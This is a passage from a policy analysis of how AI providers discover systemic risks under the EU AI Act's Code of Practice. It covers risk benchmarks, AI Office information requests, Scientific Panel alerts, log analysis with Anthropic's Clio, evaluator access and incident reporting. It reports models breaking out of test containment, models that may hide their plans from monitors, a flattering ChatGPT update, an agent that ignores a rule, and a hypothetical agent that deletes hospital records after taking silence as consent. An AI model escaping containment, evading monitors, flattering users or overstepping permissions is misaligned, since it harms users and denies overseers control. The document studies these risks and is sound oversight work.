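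The choice of benchmarks explains part of this result. Five of the six were ones that leading developers commonly reported, and they test general knowledge, common sense, reasoning, truthfulness and social bias. The sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, is a newer set of difficult questions written by experts. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks and did not cover the specialised tests that companies and government institutes run on dangerous capabilities. Newer benchmarks may also have filled some gaps since the study was published in August 2025. The study found that popular benchmarks are not enough, but it did not establish that no suitable tests exist.

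Appendix 2 requires benchmarks of capabilities specific to the risk, so a provider that wants an exemption can't substitute a good result on a general knowledge benchmark for a missing test of self-replication. If no suitable lightweight benchmark exists, the provider has no sound way to meet the criterion and should assess the model in full.

#### Averages and worst cases

The Systemic Risk Index, which Emmerson and colleagues built for the organisation EuroSafeAI, uses benchmarks more relevant to the Code. It groups 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under the four specified risks. Each of 18 models first answers the original items, but these answers don't count towards the final score because the models may have memorised the items. The models then respond to four reworded or reframed versions of each item, and to a simulated workplace situation that pressures them to comply.

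The index can either average all the scores for an item or use only the lowest, which is the worst case. Higher scores mean safer behaviour, and under the worst-case method the 18 models' scores fell by 14 to 37 points. Two models with similar averages can therefore perform considerably differently when the wording or situation is unfavourable. Appendix 2 doesn't specify which kind of score a provider should compare.

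Some of the fall comes from requiring safe behavior in all five conditions. A model that behaved safely 90% of the time in each condition, independently and at random, would average 90% but behave safely in all five only 0.9^5 ≈ 59% of the time. Its score would fall by 31 points even if no wording were more dangerous than the others. That inconsistency still matters to the public, who will phrase requests in many ways, but it doesn't reveal a specific weakness. In a blind check, a human rater judged that only 83% of the sampled changes preserved the original harm, so some low scores may reflect a different question. Items on manipulation were the least consistent.

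The index also shows that whether one model counts as "safer" than another can depend on the weight given to capability. Users can combine a model's safety score *s* with a measure of its capability *c*, using the formula *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*, where *w* is the weight on capability. For example, with no weight on capability, a capable model with *s* = 80 and *c* = 50 leads a weaker one with *s* = 65 and *c* = 20 by 80 to 65. When safety and capability are weighted equally (*w* = 0.5), the weaker model leads by 72 to 63.

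Appendix 2 uses benchmarks to compare capabilities but considers propensities only through "known differences" between the models. A less capable model with more harmful propensities could therefore easily meet the benchmark criterion, and the provider would notice those propensities only if it had tested for them or learned of them in some other way.

Emmerson and colleagues say that their index is not a complete measure of systemic risk or legal compliance. It has only about 63 items per benchmark, too few to establish a 2-point margin on any single benchmark. A provider could still use the same design by giving both models every version of every item and reading the cases in which the reference model behaved safely and the new model did not. A cluster of such cases would be a reason to refuse the exemption and reopen the list of candidate risks, even if the two models' total scores were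 equal.

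## Information from the AI Office, the Scientific Panel and safety institutes

A provider learns about its competitors' models mainly from what those competitors choose to publish, while the AI Office can compare confidential reports from every signatory. This is a good reason for the Code to make the AI Office, along with the Scientific Panel and endorsed initiatives, the third source of information for a provider's list of candidate risks.

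Measure 2.1 of the European Commission's text also covers what these bodies publish, so a signatory can't excuse leaving a risk off its list by saying that none of them contacted it. But the signatory has to consider only "relevant" information, and a risk that the AI Office points out is still screened in the same way as any other candidate.

### Which initiatives count

The Code's one example of an endorsed initiative is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and there appears to be no public list of others. The Code's wording leaves some doubt about whether the AI Office has formally endorsed the network or the drafters only expected it to.

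The network links government bodies that study and test advanced models, including the UK's AI Security Institute, its American and Japanese counterparts, and the AI Office. In December 2025 it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name gives signatories little reason to ignore the network's publications, since signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in light of the Code's purpose.

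Institutes in the network have jointly tested the same models, including models acting as agents in different languages, largely to make their testing methods comparable. The results probably help a provider decide how to test more than they help it find risks it has overlooked, although a failure that appears in only one language could suggest a candidate risk.

Findings that one institute publishes on its own might not, on a literal reading, count as coming from the network. This makes little practical difference, because a provider that searches the literature properly will find the publication anyway and can treat it as model-independent information. However, the provider decides how widely to search the literature, whereas it must consider any relevant information that an endorsed body releases.

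Measure 2.1 doesn't mention the Advisory Forum, which the Commission appointed at the same time as the Scientific Panel. The Brussels Times reports that the Forum's members come from academia, civil society and industry, and that the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent roles in it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the members discussed AI companions as a possible subject for their advice. That subject is closely related to mental-health harm from chatbots, a disputed candidate for a systemic risk. Signatories would have to take the Forum's advice into account under the third stream only if the AI Office passed it on or endorsed the Forum for this purpose.

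### What the AI Office receives

Most of what the AI Office knows about particular models comes from their providers. Signatories give it their unredacted Frameworks, and every update to them, within five business days of confirming them. They also send a Model Report for each model and report serious incidents.

Measure 7.2 requires the provider to describe in its Model Report the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risks would no longer hold. This part of the report could be especially useful for finding risks. Suppose six providers all assume that a model's written reasoning reveals what it is planning. A single discovery that models can hide their plans would undermine all six assessments. The AI Office can see that the providers share this assumption, while each provider knows only that it has made the assumption itself.

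The AI Office is also more likely than any one company to hear of a rare fault. If ten providers have similar models and each has an independent 20% chance of noticing the fault within six months, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. The other providers benefit only if the AI Office recognises that the report matters to them and finds a way to warn them.

People outside the providers have had their own channels since August 2026. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, describes three:

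- **A public complaint tool**, which any person or organisation can use to report suspected breaches that fall under the AI Office's exclusive authority.
- **A channel for downstream providers**, the companies that build a general-purpose model into their own products.
- **A whistleblower tool**, through which people who work with AI providers can report possible breaches confidentially.

In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter asked for a whistleblower channel that would allow anonymous communication and give whistleblowers the same rights as member states' channels do.

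These channels are for reporting breaches of the law, a narrower subject than risk. A clinic may notice that its chatbot has started to discourage patients from seeing a doctor but not suspect that the model's provider has broken any rule, so it has no obvious reason to complain. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can use a well-supported complaint as the factual basis for an inquiry.

### How confidentiality limits warnings

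Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, and everyone else involved in applying the Act, to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. The Code's recitals confirm that this protection covers what signatories send to the AI Office. The AI Office therefore can't simply forward one company's Model Report to a competitor, even if the competitor's model probably has the same fault.

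Article 78 protects confidential information, but it does not affect authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings. It also lets the Commission share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under suitable confidentiality agreements. The AI Office can therefore tell providers about a danger without revealing the confidential details behind it. For example, it could warn that some test environments let models reach the internet through the server that supplies their software, and advise providers to check their logs for outside connections. This warning would not name a company or disclose how anyone trained a model.

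When there are only a few providers, even a careful warning may reveal which one reported the problem. If one company has just suspended its tests, the others will probably guess that the problem arose there. The AI Office could make the warning vaguer, but that would make it less useful. Anthropic found its problematic test runs because it knew what to look for, and a general reminder to "review the security of testing" would have helped it much less. It may be better to ask every provider the same specific question, because the question doesn't show whose report prompted it.

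Confidentiality also limits what the Scientific Panel can disclose. Its members sign declarations of confidentiality. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the secretariat publishes the panel's opinions and recommendations unless this would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests.

### What comes back to providers

By early December 2026, the AI Office had published or sent out a fair amount of material, but most of it was about how to comply with the Act.

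| Type of information | Public record by early December 2026 | What a provider can learn about risks |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Guidelines on which models and companies the Act covers | Whether it must search for systemic risks, but not what to look for |
| Reports on methods | October reports on external evaluators and on responsibility for risk | How to organise a search that might find more |
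| Formal requests for information | Requests in August and November | Sometimes a specific danger, if the question describes one |
| Opinions and hearings of the Scientific Panel | No published opinion on a particular risk | Potentially a new candidate risk, with the reasons for it |
| Qualified alerts | None made public | A suspected danger from a particular model, if the provider hears of it |
| The AI Office's own model evaluations | None announced | A fault in the provider's own model |

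The guidelines are the clearest example of information that helps providers only with compliance. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that they cover questions such as what counts as a general-purpose model and when a provider must notify the Commission. A provider could follow them fully without learning of any new way its model might cause harm.

The European Commission's report on the proposed scoring of external evaluators, published on 21 October, is a little more useful. The AI Office wants evaluators to be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Independent evaluators are more likely to report unwelcome findings, so the advice could help providers identify new candidate risks, but the report discusses the evaluators rather than the dangers they might find. The Commission's report on responsibility for risk, published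 a week later, is useful in the same indirect way.

Providers can learn more about particular dangers from the European Commission's announcements. On 9 October the Commission held a special meeting of the Scientific Panel, and it published the subjects: incidents in which developers had lost control of models, whether people can still monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. A signatory that had never considered whether its monitoring would work on its next model could have added that question to its own search for risks that day.

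### How a qualified alert works

A qualified alert is the Act's most formal warning about a risk. The European Commission's *Article 90* text and the 2025 regulation on the panel set out the procedure:

1. **A member starts work.** Any member of the panel can decide to prepare an alert. If at least three members request it, the chair can ask the secretariat to organise a hearing at which outsiders give evidence.
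2. **The panel seeks information from the provider, if necessary.** The member in charge of the task, called the rapporteur, can ask the Commission to send the provider a request under Article 91(3). At least a third of the panel must support this, which means 20 of its 60 members. The AI Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate.
3. **The panel establishes the grounds.** It must have reason to suspect either that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk.
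4. **The panel writes the alert.** It describes the facts, gives its reasons and names the provider's point of contact.
5. **The members vote.** Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) gives the rule, which is a simple majority of all members, so 31 of the 60 must agree. The panel then sends the alert through a secure interface, where it can later correct or withdraw it.
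6. **The Commission decides what to do.** After informing the AI Board, it may ask the provider for information, evaluate the model or demand changes. It doesn't have to do any of these.

The first ground for an alert is broader than the Code's filter because it requires only a reason to suspect a concrete risk and doesn't mention high-impact capabilities. The panel could therefore raise a danger that a strict assessor would exclude. But the ground is also narrower, because an alert has to concern a particular model. The panel could more easily warn that one new model helps people attack power stations than that all chatbots are gradually making their users lonelier.

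The rules on confidential evidence could make a majority hard to reach. When the Commission obtains information for the panel under Article 91(3), only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task may see it, and the regulation provides for two contributors. At least 28 of the 31 members who vote for the alert would then have to rely on their colleagues' account of evidence they couldn't read. Members are also paid only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so a member who spends several weeks preparing an alert on their own initiative receives only expenses, although this is how the panel is most likely to find something the AI Office has missed.

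A qualified alert from the scientific panel may not reach the providers that could use it. Article 90 doesn't require the Commission to tell the provider concerned what the panel suspects, or to tell other providers with similar models. The regulation's list of documents for publication includes opinions and recommendations but doesn't include alerts by name. An alert could therefore lead to a long investigation of one provider while others remain unaware of the risk.

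No qualified alert had become public by early December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from 25 November, describes the panel's work without mentioning one. This is fairly good evidence that the panel has not issued an alert, but not proof, because alerts aren't automatically published.

The panel has also had little time. The Commission invited applications in June 2025 (European Commission, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025). It appointed the members only on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), ten months after providers' duties began to apply. The members first met in person on 23 November, when they were still working out the scope of their first projects.

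Those projects cover evaluations, cyber risk, chemical and biological weapons and similar threats, loss of control, and "harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks". Most of these match the four specified risks, which every signatory must list anyway. The panel's work on them may help providers write better scenarios, but new candidate risks are more likely to come from the work on socio-technical risks, which arise from how people and institutions use the technology. The Commission also invited members to suggest their own topics.

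### What the AI Office has asked providers

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the information it needs to check whether a provider complies with the Act. In each request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026, less than a month after its enforcement powers took effect. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, writes that the companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Separate requests about copyright and summaries of training data went to more than 30 companies.

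The safety questions covered security, the use of independent external evaluators, and monitoring after release. These are mainly questions about compliance, such as whether a provider has a monitoring programme. But Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. This gave providers a reason to consider their own test environments as a source of systemic risk, if they had not already done so.

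#### The questions about escaped models

Euronews reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily given the AI Office documents, which it found insufficient, according to Constantin. On 6 November the AI Office sent the two companies further questions about the summer's breaches, as Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters in Lisbon. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that incident reports were arriving but did not give the Commission an overall picture.

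According to a press report that Uuk summarises, the AI Office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the case had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The Scientific Panel contributed some of the questions.

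The question about monitoring comes closest to describing a risk. Providers increasingly rely on automated monitors to detect dangerous actions by agents. If newer models are harder to monitor, a provider could see fewer alarms and wrongly conclude that its models have become safer. The provider could add undetected monitoring failures to its candidate risks and test whether its monitors still catch misbehaviour that it has planted.

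Only two companies received these questions, but the Commission described most of them publicly on 25 November. That description is relevant information released by the AI Office's parent body, so a purposive reading of Measure 2.1 would require other signatories to take it into account and consider breaches of containment too.

The answers would be more valuable than the questions, because a full list of escapes from two leading developers would show which kinds of test environment fail, how often they fail, and whether the models were trying to get out. The confidentiality rules in Article 78 will keep much of this from other providers, but the AI Office could publish the general patterns.

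#### Whether the Act covers tests

Some lawyers argue that the AI Office has no authority over these incidents because the Act excludes models used only for research before release. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the investigation raises this question. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules will not apply during testing but will apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

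The official's interpretation would give the AI Office authority over an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but it would be a poor basis for early warning. If staff stopped a prototype just before it escaped, the developer might not have to report it, because nothing had affected the market. The AI Office would then hear only about successful escapes and miss the failed attempts that could have helped to prevent them.

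For models that a provider does intend to release, however, the Code's first recital says that providers should assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. The dispute therefore matters most for internal prototypes such as the one OpenAI was testing.

### Whether the AI Office can keep up

Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff in July 2026, days before the enforcement powers took effect. A year earlier, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI Safety unit and 200 across the whole team implementing the Act. If the unit Stan describes is the AI Safety unit, it had about a third of the staff the chairs had called for.

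If there are 5 to 15 providers, as the chairs expected, the unit's 36 people would work out to between two and seven per provider. That may be enough to read Frameworks and Model Reports closely, but it leaves little time to compare them or run independent tests. If the compute threshold brings in dozens more companies, the unit will have less than one person for each.

The chairs also wrote that AI Office staff were excellent but constantly faced urgent deadlines, so it was "nobody's job" to follow the frontier of AI development and consider what it meant for the office. They recommended a foresight unit staffed by people with a strong technical record.

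The AI Office has since done some of this work. In November 2026 it gave the Advisory Forum an overview of technological developments that covered AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, which is the capability behind the disputed candidate risk of concentrated power. The AI Board heard a similar presentation two days later. This is a good sign, but an occasional overview is less than the permanent unit the chairs wanted, and it helps providers only if the AI Office shares it with them.

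#### Who told Brussels about the breaches

Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post. 高 reports that he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

Commission officials gave a different account on 31 July, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before the news became public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express. Both accounts could be true if the companies told the Commission shortly before publishing and the Parliament heard nothing until afterwards. The officials did not say how much notice they had received, and a few hours would have been too little to warn other providers.

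Benifei's broader point is better supported than his specific complaint. In Lisbon, Virkkunen acknowledged that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. Stricter reporting deadlines would not have solved the problem, because a provider can't report an escape it hasn't noticed, and Anthropic's went undetected for months.

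Virkkunen has nevertheless presented the EU's response as active. In Dublin in October she said that the AI Office had started to enforce the rules, and in Lisbon that it was analysing the companies' first answers and could open formal investigations. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that the Act isn't being enforced, but it doesn't address the concern about finding risks, because most of these steps react to events that have already happened.

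In November, three civil society groups identified the same weakness in an open letter to EU leaders. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to check those claims, for example on computing power and evaluation results. They also wanted the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

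The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and Article 92 lets the Commission appoint members of the Scientific Panel to evaluate a model on its behalf. Such an evaluation would be the AI Office's most direct way to discover a danger that the provider has missed and no customer or employee has reported. To find an unlisted risk, however, the evaluators would need time for open-ended testing as well as for checking the results in the provider's Model Report.

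## Finding new risks after release

Evaluators have limited time to test a model, but customers keep finding new uses for it as long as it is on sale. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much a year earlier. Tests designed before that change would have contained few such conversations, however carefully OpenAI ran them.

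After release, persistent attackers can also probe a model, and developers can build it into products the provider has never seen. The model may change too, because providers keep retraining models and connecting them to new tools.

The Code calls the search for such problems "post-market monitoring". It starts when the provider places the model on the market and ends when the provider withdraws it. Under Measure 3.5, the provider should use monitoring to determine whether a risk it accepted may have become unacceptable and whether its Model Report needs an update. Signatories must take into account the measure's eleven example methods but need not use every one. A signatory that runs its own products on the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, must also monitor the model inside those products.

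### Reports, forums and bounties

The cheapest way to find new risks after release is to let people report problems. The Code suggests collecting user feedback, providing incident forms and anonymous reporting channels, and talking frequently with the groups a model affects.

Feedback buttons work well for reporting problems that annoy users, but they often miss harmful responses that users like. For example, someone whose chatbot praises a reckless business plan will probably press "thumbs up". A relative or a doctor may notice the harm first, so an anonymous form open to people without an account could catch cases that the buttons miss.

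Providers can also watch public forums, social media, software repositories and known malware for signs of how people use the model. For example, staff might find a program that calls the model to write fraudulent emails, or a popular guide to removing its safeguards. Watermarks and other hidden marks help staff recognise the model's output when it appears elsewhere, such as in a disinformation campaign.

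Public posts are hard to verify. Fortune (2025) reported that after OpenAI withdrew a faulty ChatGPT update in 2025, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published what he said were the model's hidden instructions from before and after the repair. OpenAI already knew its instructions, but a competitor could have used the post as a lead and checked its own model's instructions for similar wording.

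In a bug bounty, a provider pays outsiders who report faults. The payment rules largely determine what they look for. A reward for extracting weapons instructions will attract people skilled at getting around safeguards, but it gives them no reason to report that the model is making teenagers lonelier. To find unlisted risks, a provider would have to pay for reports of unexpected harms outside its categories, which would lead to more disputes over which reports deserve a reward.

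Some evidence is available only to the provider. Many companies hide their models' written reasoning from customers, so the Code suggests that they monitor it themselves. An agent's final answer might look harmless even though its reasoning shows that the agent decided to ignore a rule.

### Analysing conversations in bulk

A popular chatbot's logs are the richest record of how people use a model, but they contain millions of messages a day, many of them private. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to find patterns in conversations with Claude without having staff read them. It works in five steps:

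1. A language model summarises each conversation in a sample by answering a question, such as what task the user wanted done. It has instructions to leave out private details. The system also records simple facts, such as the number of messages.
2. Another model turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar summaries get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts the summaries into groups.
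3. The system discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads samples from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description. A further check removes any group whose description contains private information.
5. The system arranges the groups, often thousands of them, under broader headings.

Analysts see a map and a tree of group titles instead of the conversations. They can colour the map by language, by how fast each group is growing or by how often Claude refused. An analyst might open the heading on writing, notice a large group of requests for formulaic text aimed at search engines, and pass it on for review.

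#### How accurate it is

Tamkin and colleagues tested the system on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It placed 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a provider could afford to do it often.

The accuracy figure measures how well the system sorts artificial conversations that the researchers generated from a fixed set of categories. It doesn't show how well the system handles conversations outside those categories, or whether an analyst would recognise a new danger on the map.

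#### What it has found

For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. In this way it found a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, so a filter that checked conversations one at a time would have missed the network.

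Anthropic also used the system to look for "unknown unknowns" after giving Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, and again before that year's American elections. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, which its rules already prohibited. Like the paper's other examples, this is better evidence that the system finds new cases of known abuse than that it finds new kinds of harm.

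Analysing users' conversations can also expose errors in a provider's safety filters. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how worrying each conversation was, then compared the ratings with the decisions of Anthropic's filters for each group of conversations. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the filters had often missed translations of sexually explicit text and had wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

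#### What it misses

The published results leave out business customers. The safety investigations include some traffic from companies that connect to Claude through Anthropic's own interface, but exclude certain organisations whose contracts forbid Anthropic from keeping their data. If a clinic with such a contract ran a chatbot that gave dangerous advice, Anthropic would find no sign of it in the logs.

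The system can also miss rare harms. A harm that occurs in one conversation in 100,000 would appear about ten times in a sample of a million, which is probably too few to form a separate group. Tamkin and colleagues say that the system is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

The results also depend on the question asked in the first step. If the system groups conversations by what users ask for, an update that makes the model flatter everyone won't change the groups, because the requests stay the same. To notice the change, analysts would have to ask how the model responded, and they would probably think to do that only if they already suspected a problem. Even then, they would see only the conversation, not whether the user later left a job or stopped taking a medicine.

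Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights, and in August 2026 it presented a pilot that lets outside researchers run studies with it. That should help, because outsiders will ask questions that Anthropic's staff would not. However, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) found in tests on a local copy that the system's privacy protections can fail despite having several layers. An audit that Anthropic commissioned found no such failure, but *CLIOPATRA* argues that the audit assumed too weak an attacker. Privacy also matters for finding risks, because customers who don't trust the analysis may insist on contracts that exclude them from it.

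### When anyone can download the model

A provider can analyze logs only if the model runs on computers it controls, or if whoever runs the model shares the logs. Once the provider publishes the weights (the model's parameters), people can run the model on their own machines, and the provider doesn't see those conversations. It also doesn't know how many users there are or what tools they have attached, and it can't close an abuser's account.

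Other developers can also retrain the model, remove its safeguards and release it under a different name. The provider may then read about an incident without realising that its own model was involved.

A provider can still learn of new risks from public sources, including forums, software repositories, research papers and reports from companies that use the model. It may also offer a hosted version and study the logs. But people who want to avoid attention have good reason to run their own copy, so misuse will tend to look rarer in the logs than it is.

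Publishing a model's parameters makes new risks easier to find, because researchers can study the model without asking permission and can examine its internals as well as its answers. The Code counts this as one way to give outside evaluators access. The disadvantage is that the provider can't undo the release. OpenAI replaced its flattering version of ChatGPT for all users in about a day, but a developer that had published the parameters of that version could only have asked people to download another one.

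A provider could reduce this problem by keeping the parameters private at first and widening access gradually in response to monitoring, which the Code gives as an example of a safety measure. For instance, it could run the model as a hosted service for several months, search the logs for unexpected uses and only then publish the parameters.

### Access for independent evaluators

Outsiders who study a closed model depend on the provider's cooperation. Measure 3.5 therefore requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to three things:

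- the version on the market that is most capable in relation to the risk
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards
- the written reasoning of both, where it exists

Signatories may grant access online, on their own premises or on hardware they supply. They must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants, and they must not train their models on an evaluator's tests without permission.

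They also promise not to retaliate, through the courts or by technical means such as blocking an account, when evaluators test the model or publish what they find. The promise applies only if evaluators do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. Evaluators must also follow the provider's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication for up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk.

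This protection appears to cover only evaluators the provider has accepted. A student who finds a fault through an ordinary account may not be protected, even though such users are quite likely to notice risks that nobody has listed.

#### The industry's objection

*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that the December 2024 draft of the Code asked too much of providers. The draft expected them to give outside evaluators, on request, enough time, engineering support, computing power and "non-restrictive" access. According to the paper, this went "far beyond the still-evolving norms", under which companies admitted selected assessors on strict terms. The paper called for the Code to accept other approaches after release, such as external research, responsible disclosure and bug bounties.

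The final text partly addresses the objection. It no longer uses the phrase "non-restrictive", it lets providers set selection criteria and security measures, and it exempts models that qualify as similarly safe or safer. Evaluators are still entitled to time, computing power and engineering support when they take part in a full assessment, but for monitoring after release the Code entitles them only to access. Bug bounties are a suggested method, but they don't replace that access.

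The objection's appeal to existing norms was weaker than its concern about security. Companies had set those norms themselves when no law required them to give outsiders access, and the Act was meant to require more. On security, a version without safeguards would be valuable to a thief, and outside evaluators can make dangerous mistakes. Irregular's tests had an open connection, which OpenAI attributes to a misconfigured environment. But a provider can address much of this risk by having evaluators work on its premises.

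Providers could still use their selection criteria to keep out critics. The scoring system that the AI Office is developing might make this harder, because a provider would have to explain why it turned down a highly rated evaluator. The European Commission says participants in the July workshop suggested how to score financial and management independence. It adds that the AI Office's views may change as the field develops.

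The position paper's objection to monitoring inside other companies' products had a clearer effect on the final text. The paper warned that such monitoring would raise privacy problems and conflict with the requirements of heavily regulated customers, and proposed that providers instead investigate the reports they receive. The final text expressly requires monitoring only inside a signatory's own products. Finding new risks from a model sold mainly to other businesses therefore depends heavily on whether those businesses notice problems and report them to the provider.

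### How an incident feeds back

Under Commitment 9 of the European Commission's text, signatories look for serious incidents by using the monitoring methods above and checking outside sources, such as police reports and incident databases. They must also tell users, and companies that modify the model or build on it, which channels they can use to report incidents.

A full incident report covers when the incident happened, who suffered what harm, the chain of events, how the model was involved, and how the signatory has responded. It also includes a root-cause analysis, which identifies the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs that produced those outputs, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed.

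The root cause of an incident is the most useful detail for finding new risks. Suppose an AI agent deletes a hospital's appointment records. If an administrator gave it the wrong permissions, the fault may be confined to that hospital. If the agent asked for approval, received no answer and took the silence as consent, any product built on the model could fail the same way, so the provider should add that behaviour to its candidate risks.

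Investigators can do this only if the evidence still exists. One of the Code's recitals warns that relevant information may be scattered, lost or overwritten by the time a provider hears of an incident, so signatories need to start keeping records beforehand. The report must also include patterns from monitoring that are connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. Ten earlier cases in which a person stopped the agent just in time would suggest that the deletion was not an isolated event.

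#### Deadlines

The time a signatory has for its first report depends on the type of harm.

| Harm to which the model led, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

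The deadlines also apply when the signatory only reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. But they run from when the signatory becomes aware of the model's involvement, so a company that monitors its models badly can report a months-old incident and still be on time.

The first report need not contain the root cause or the patterns from monitoring. Signatories add information at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. This order is sensible because an investigation can easily take longer than two days, but the AI Office may wait months for the information that would help it warn other providers.

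#### Reopening the assessment

An incident leads to a new search for risks if it materially undermines the provider's reasons for accepting the existing ones. Measure 7.6 gives five examples of what can do so:

- A condition has come true that the provider had named in advance as one that would invalidate its reasoning.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, or soon will.
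- People use the model differently or build it into different kinds of product.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- Something suggests that the earlier assessment was materially wrong, such as a much better testing method.

The provider must then repeat the full assessment, starting with its list of candidate risks, and update its Model Report. It has "a reasonable amount of time" to do this, unless it plans to change the model, in which case it must finish before customers get the new version.

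The position paper on the second draft also opposed that draft's proposal for six-monthly reports, saying they would take up safety researchers' time and produce redundant documents. The final text keeps the six-month interval for Model Reports on a provider's most capable models, except those that are unchanged, about to be replaced, or similarly safe or safer for every identified risk.

The exception to the six-monthly deadline applies when a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances are unchanged, even if the number of users has grown tenfold or teenagers have started using it as a companion. A major change in use is a separate reason for an update, but a provider will notice it only if it monitors how the model is used. The exception's weakness is that it also covers providers that don't monitor use, for which the deadline would have been most useful.

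### Three cases

The following cases differ in what revealed the problem and how quickly. The first two happened before the Commission could enforce the Act, and the first also happened before the Code existed.

| | Flattering ChatGPT update | Espionage with Claude | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the model | Released | Released | Under test |
| Signal | User feedback, public complaints and internal monitoring | Sustained suspicious activity on the provider's service | Search of old logs after another breach |
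| Time until the provider knew | About 3 days from the start of the rollout | Unknown, because Anthropic gives no start date | Up to 55 days |
| Time until outsiders heard from the provider | 2 more days | Victims within about 10 days, the public after about 2 months | 29 more days |

#### The update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version praised almost any idea, encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced anger and doubt. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that it also supported users' delusions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

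By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI responded quickly, but the problem was not entirely new to it. Its published specification for model behaviour included an instruction not to be sycophantic, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune, and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Yet none of the tests before release measured sycophancy, and research on emotional reliance had not become part of the release process. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because a small trial with real users had gone well.

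The trial was a poor check for flattery. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and it judged the trial partly by the same kind of rating. If users reward flattery, a model trained to please them will do well in a trial judged on whether they liked its answers. Public complaints were more informative because they came from people who had looked at the answers and found them disturbing.

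The Code's rule on deliberate changes might not have prevented the release. It requires a provider to reassess a model before release if the provider expects the model's propensities to change materially, but OpenAI had expected this update to be fairly subtle. The company has since said that it will treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when its measurements look good.

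#### The espionage campaign

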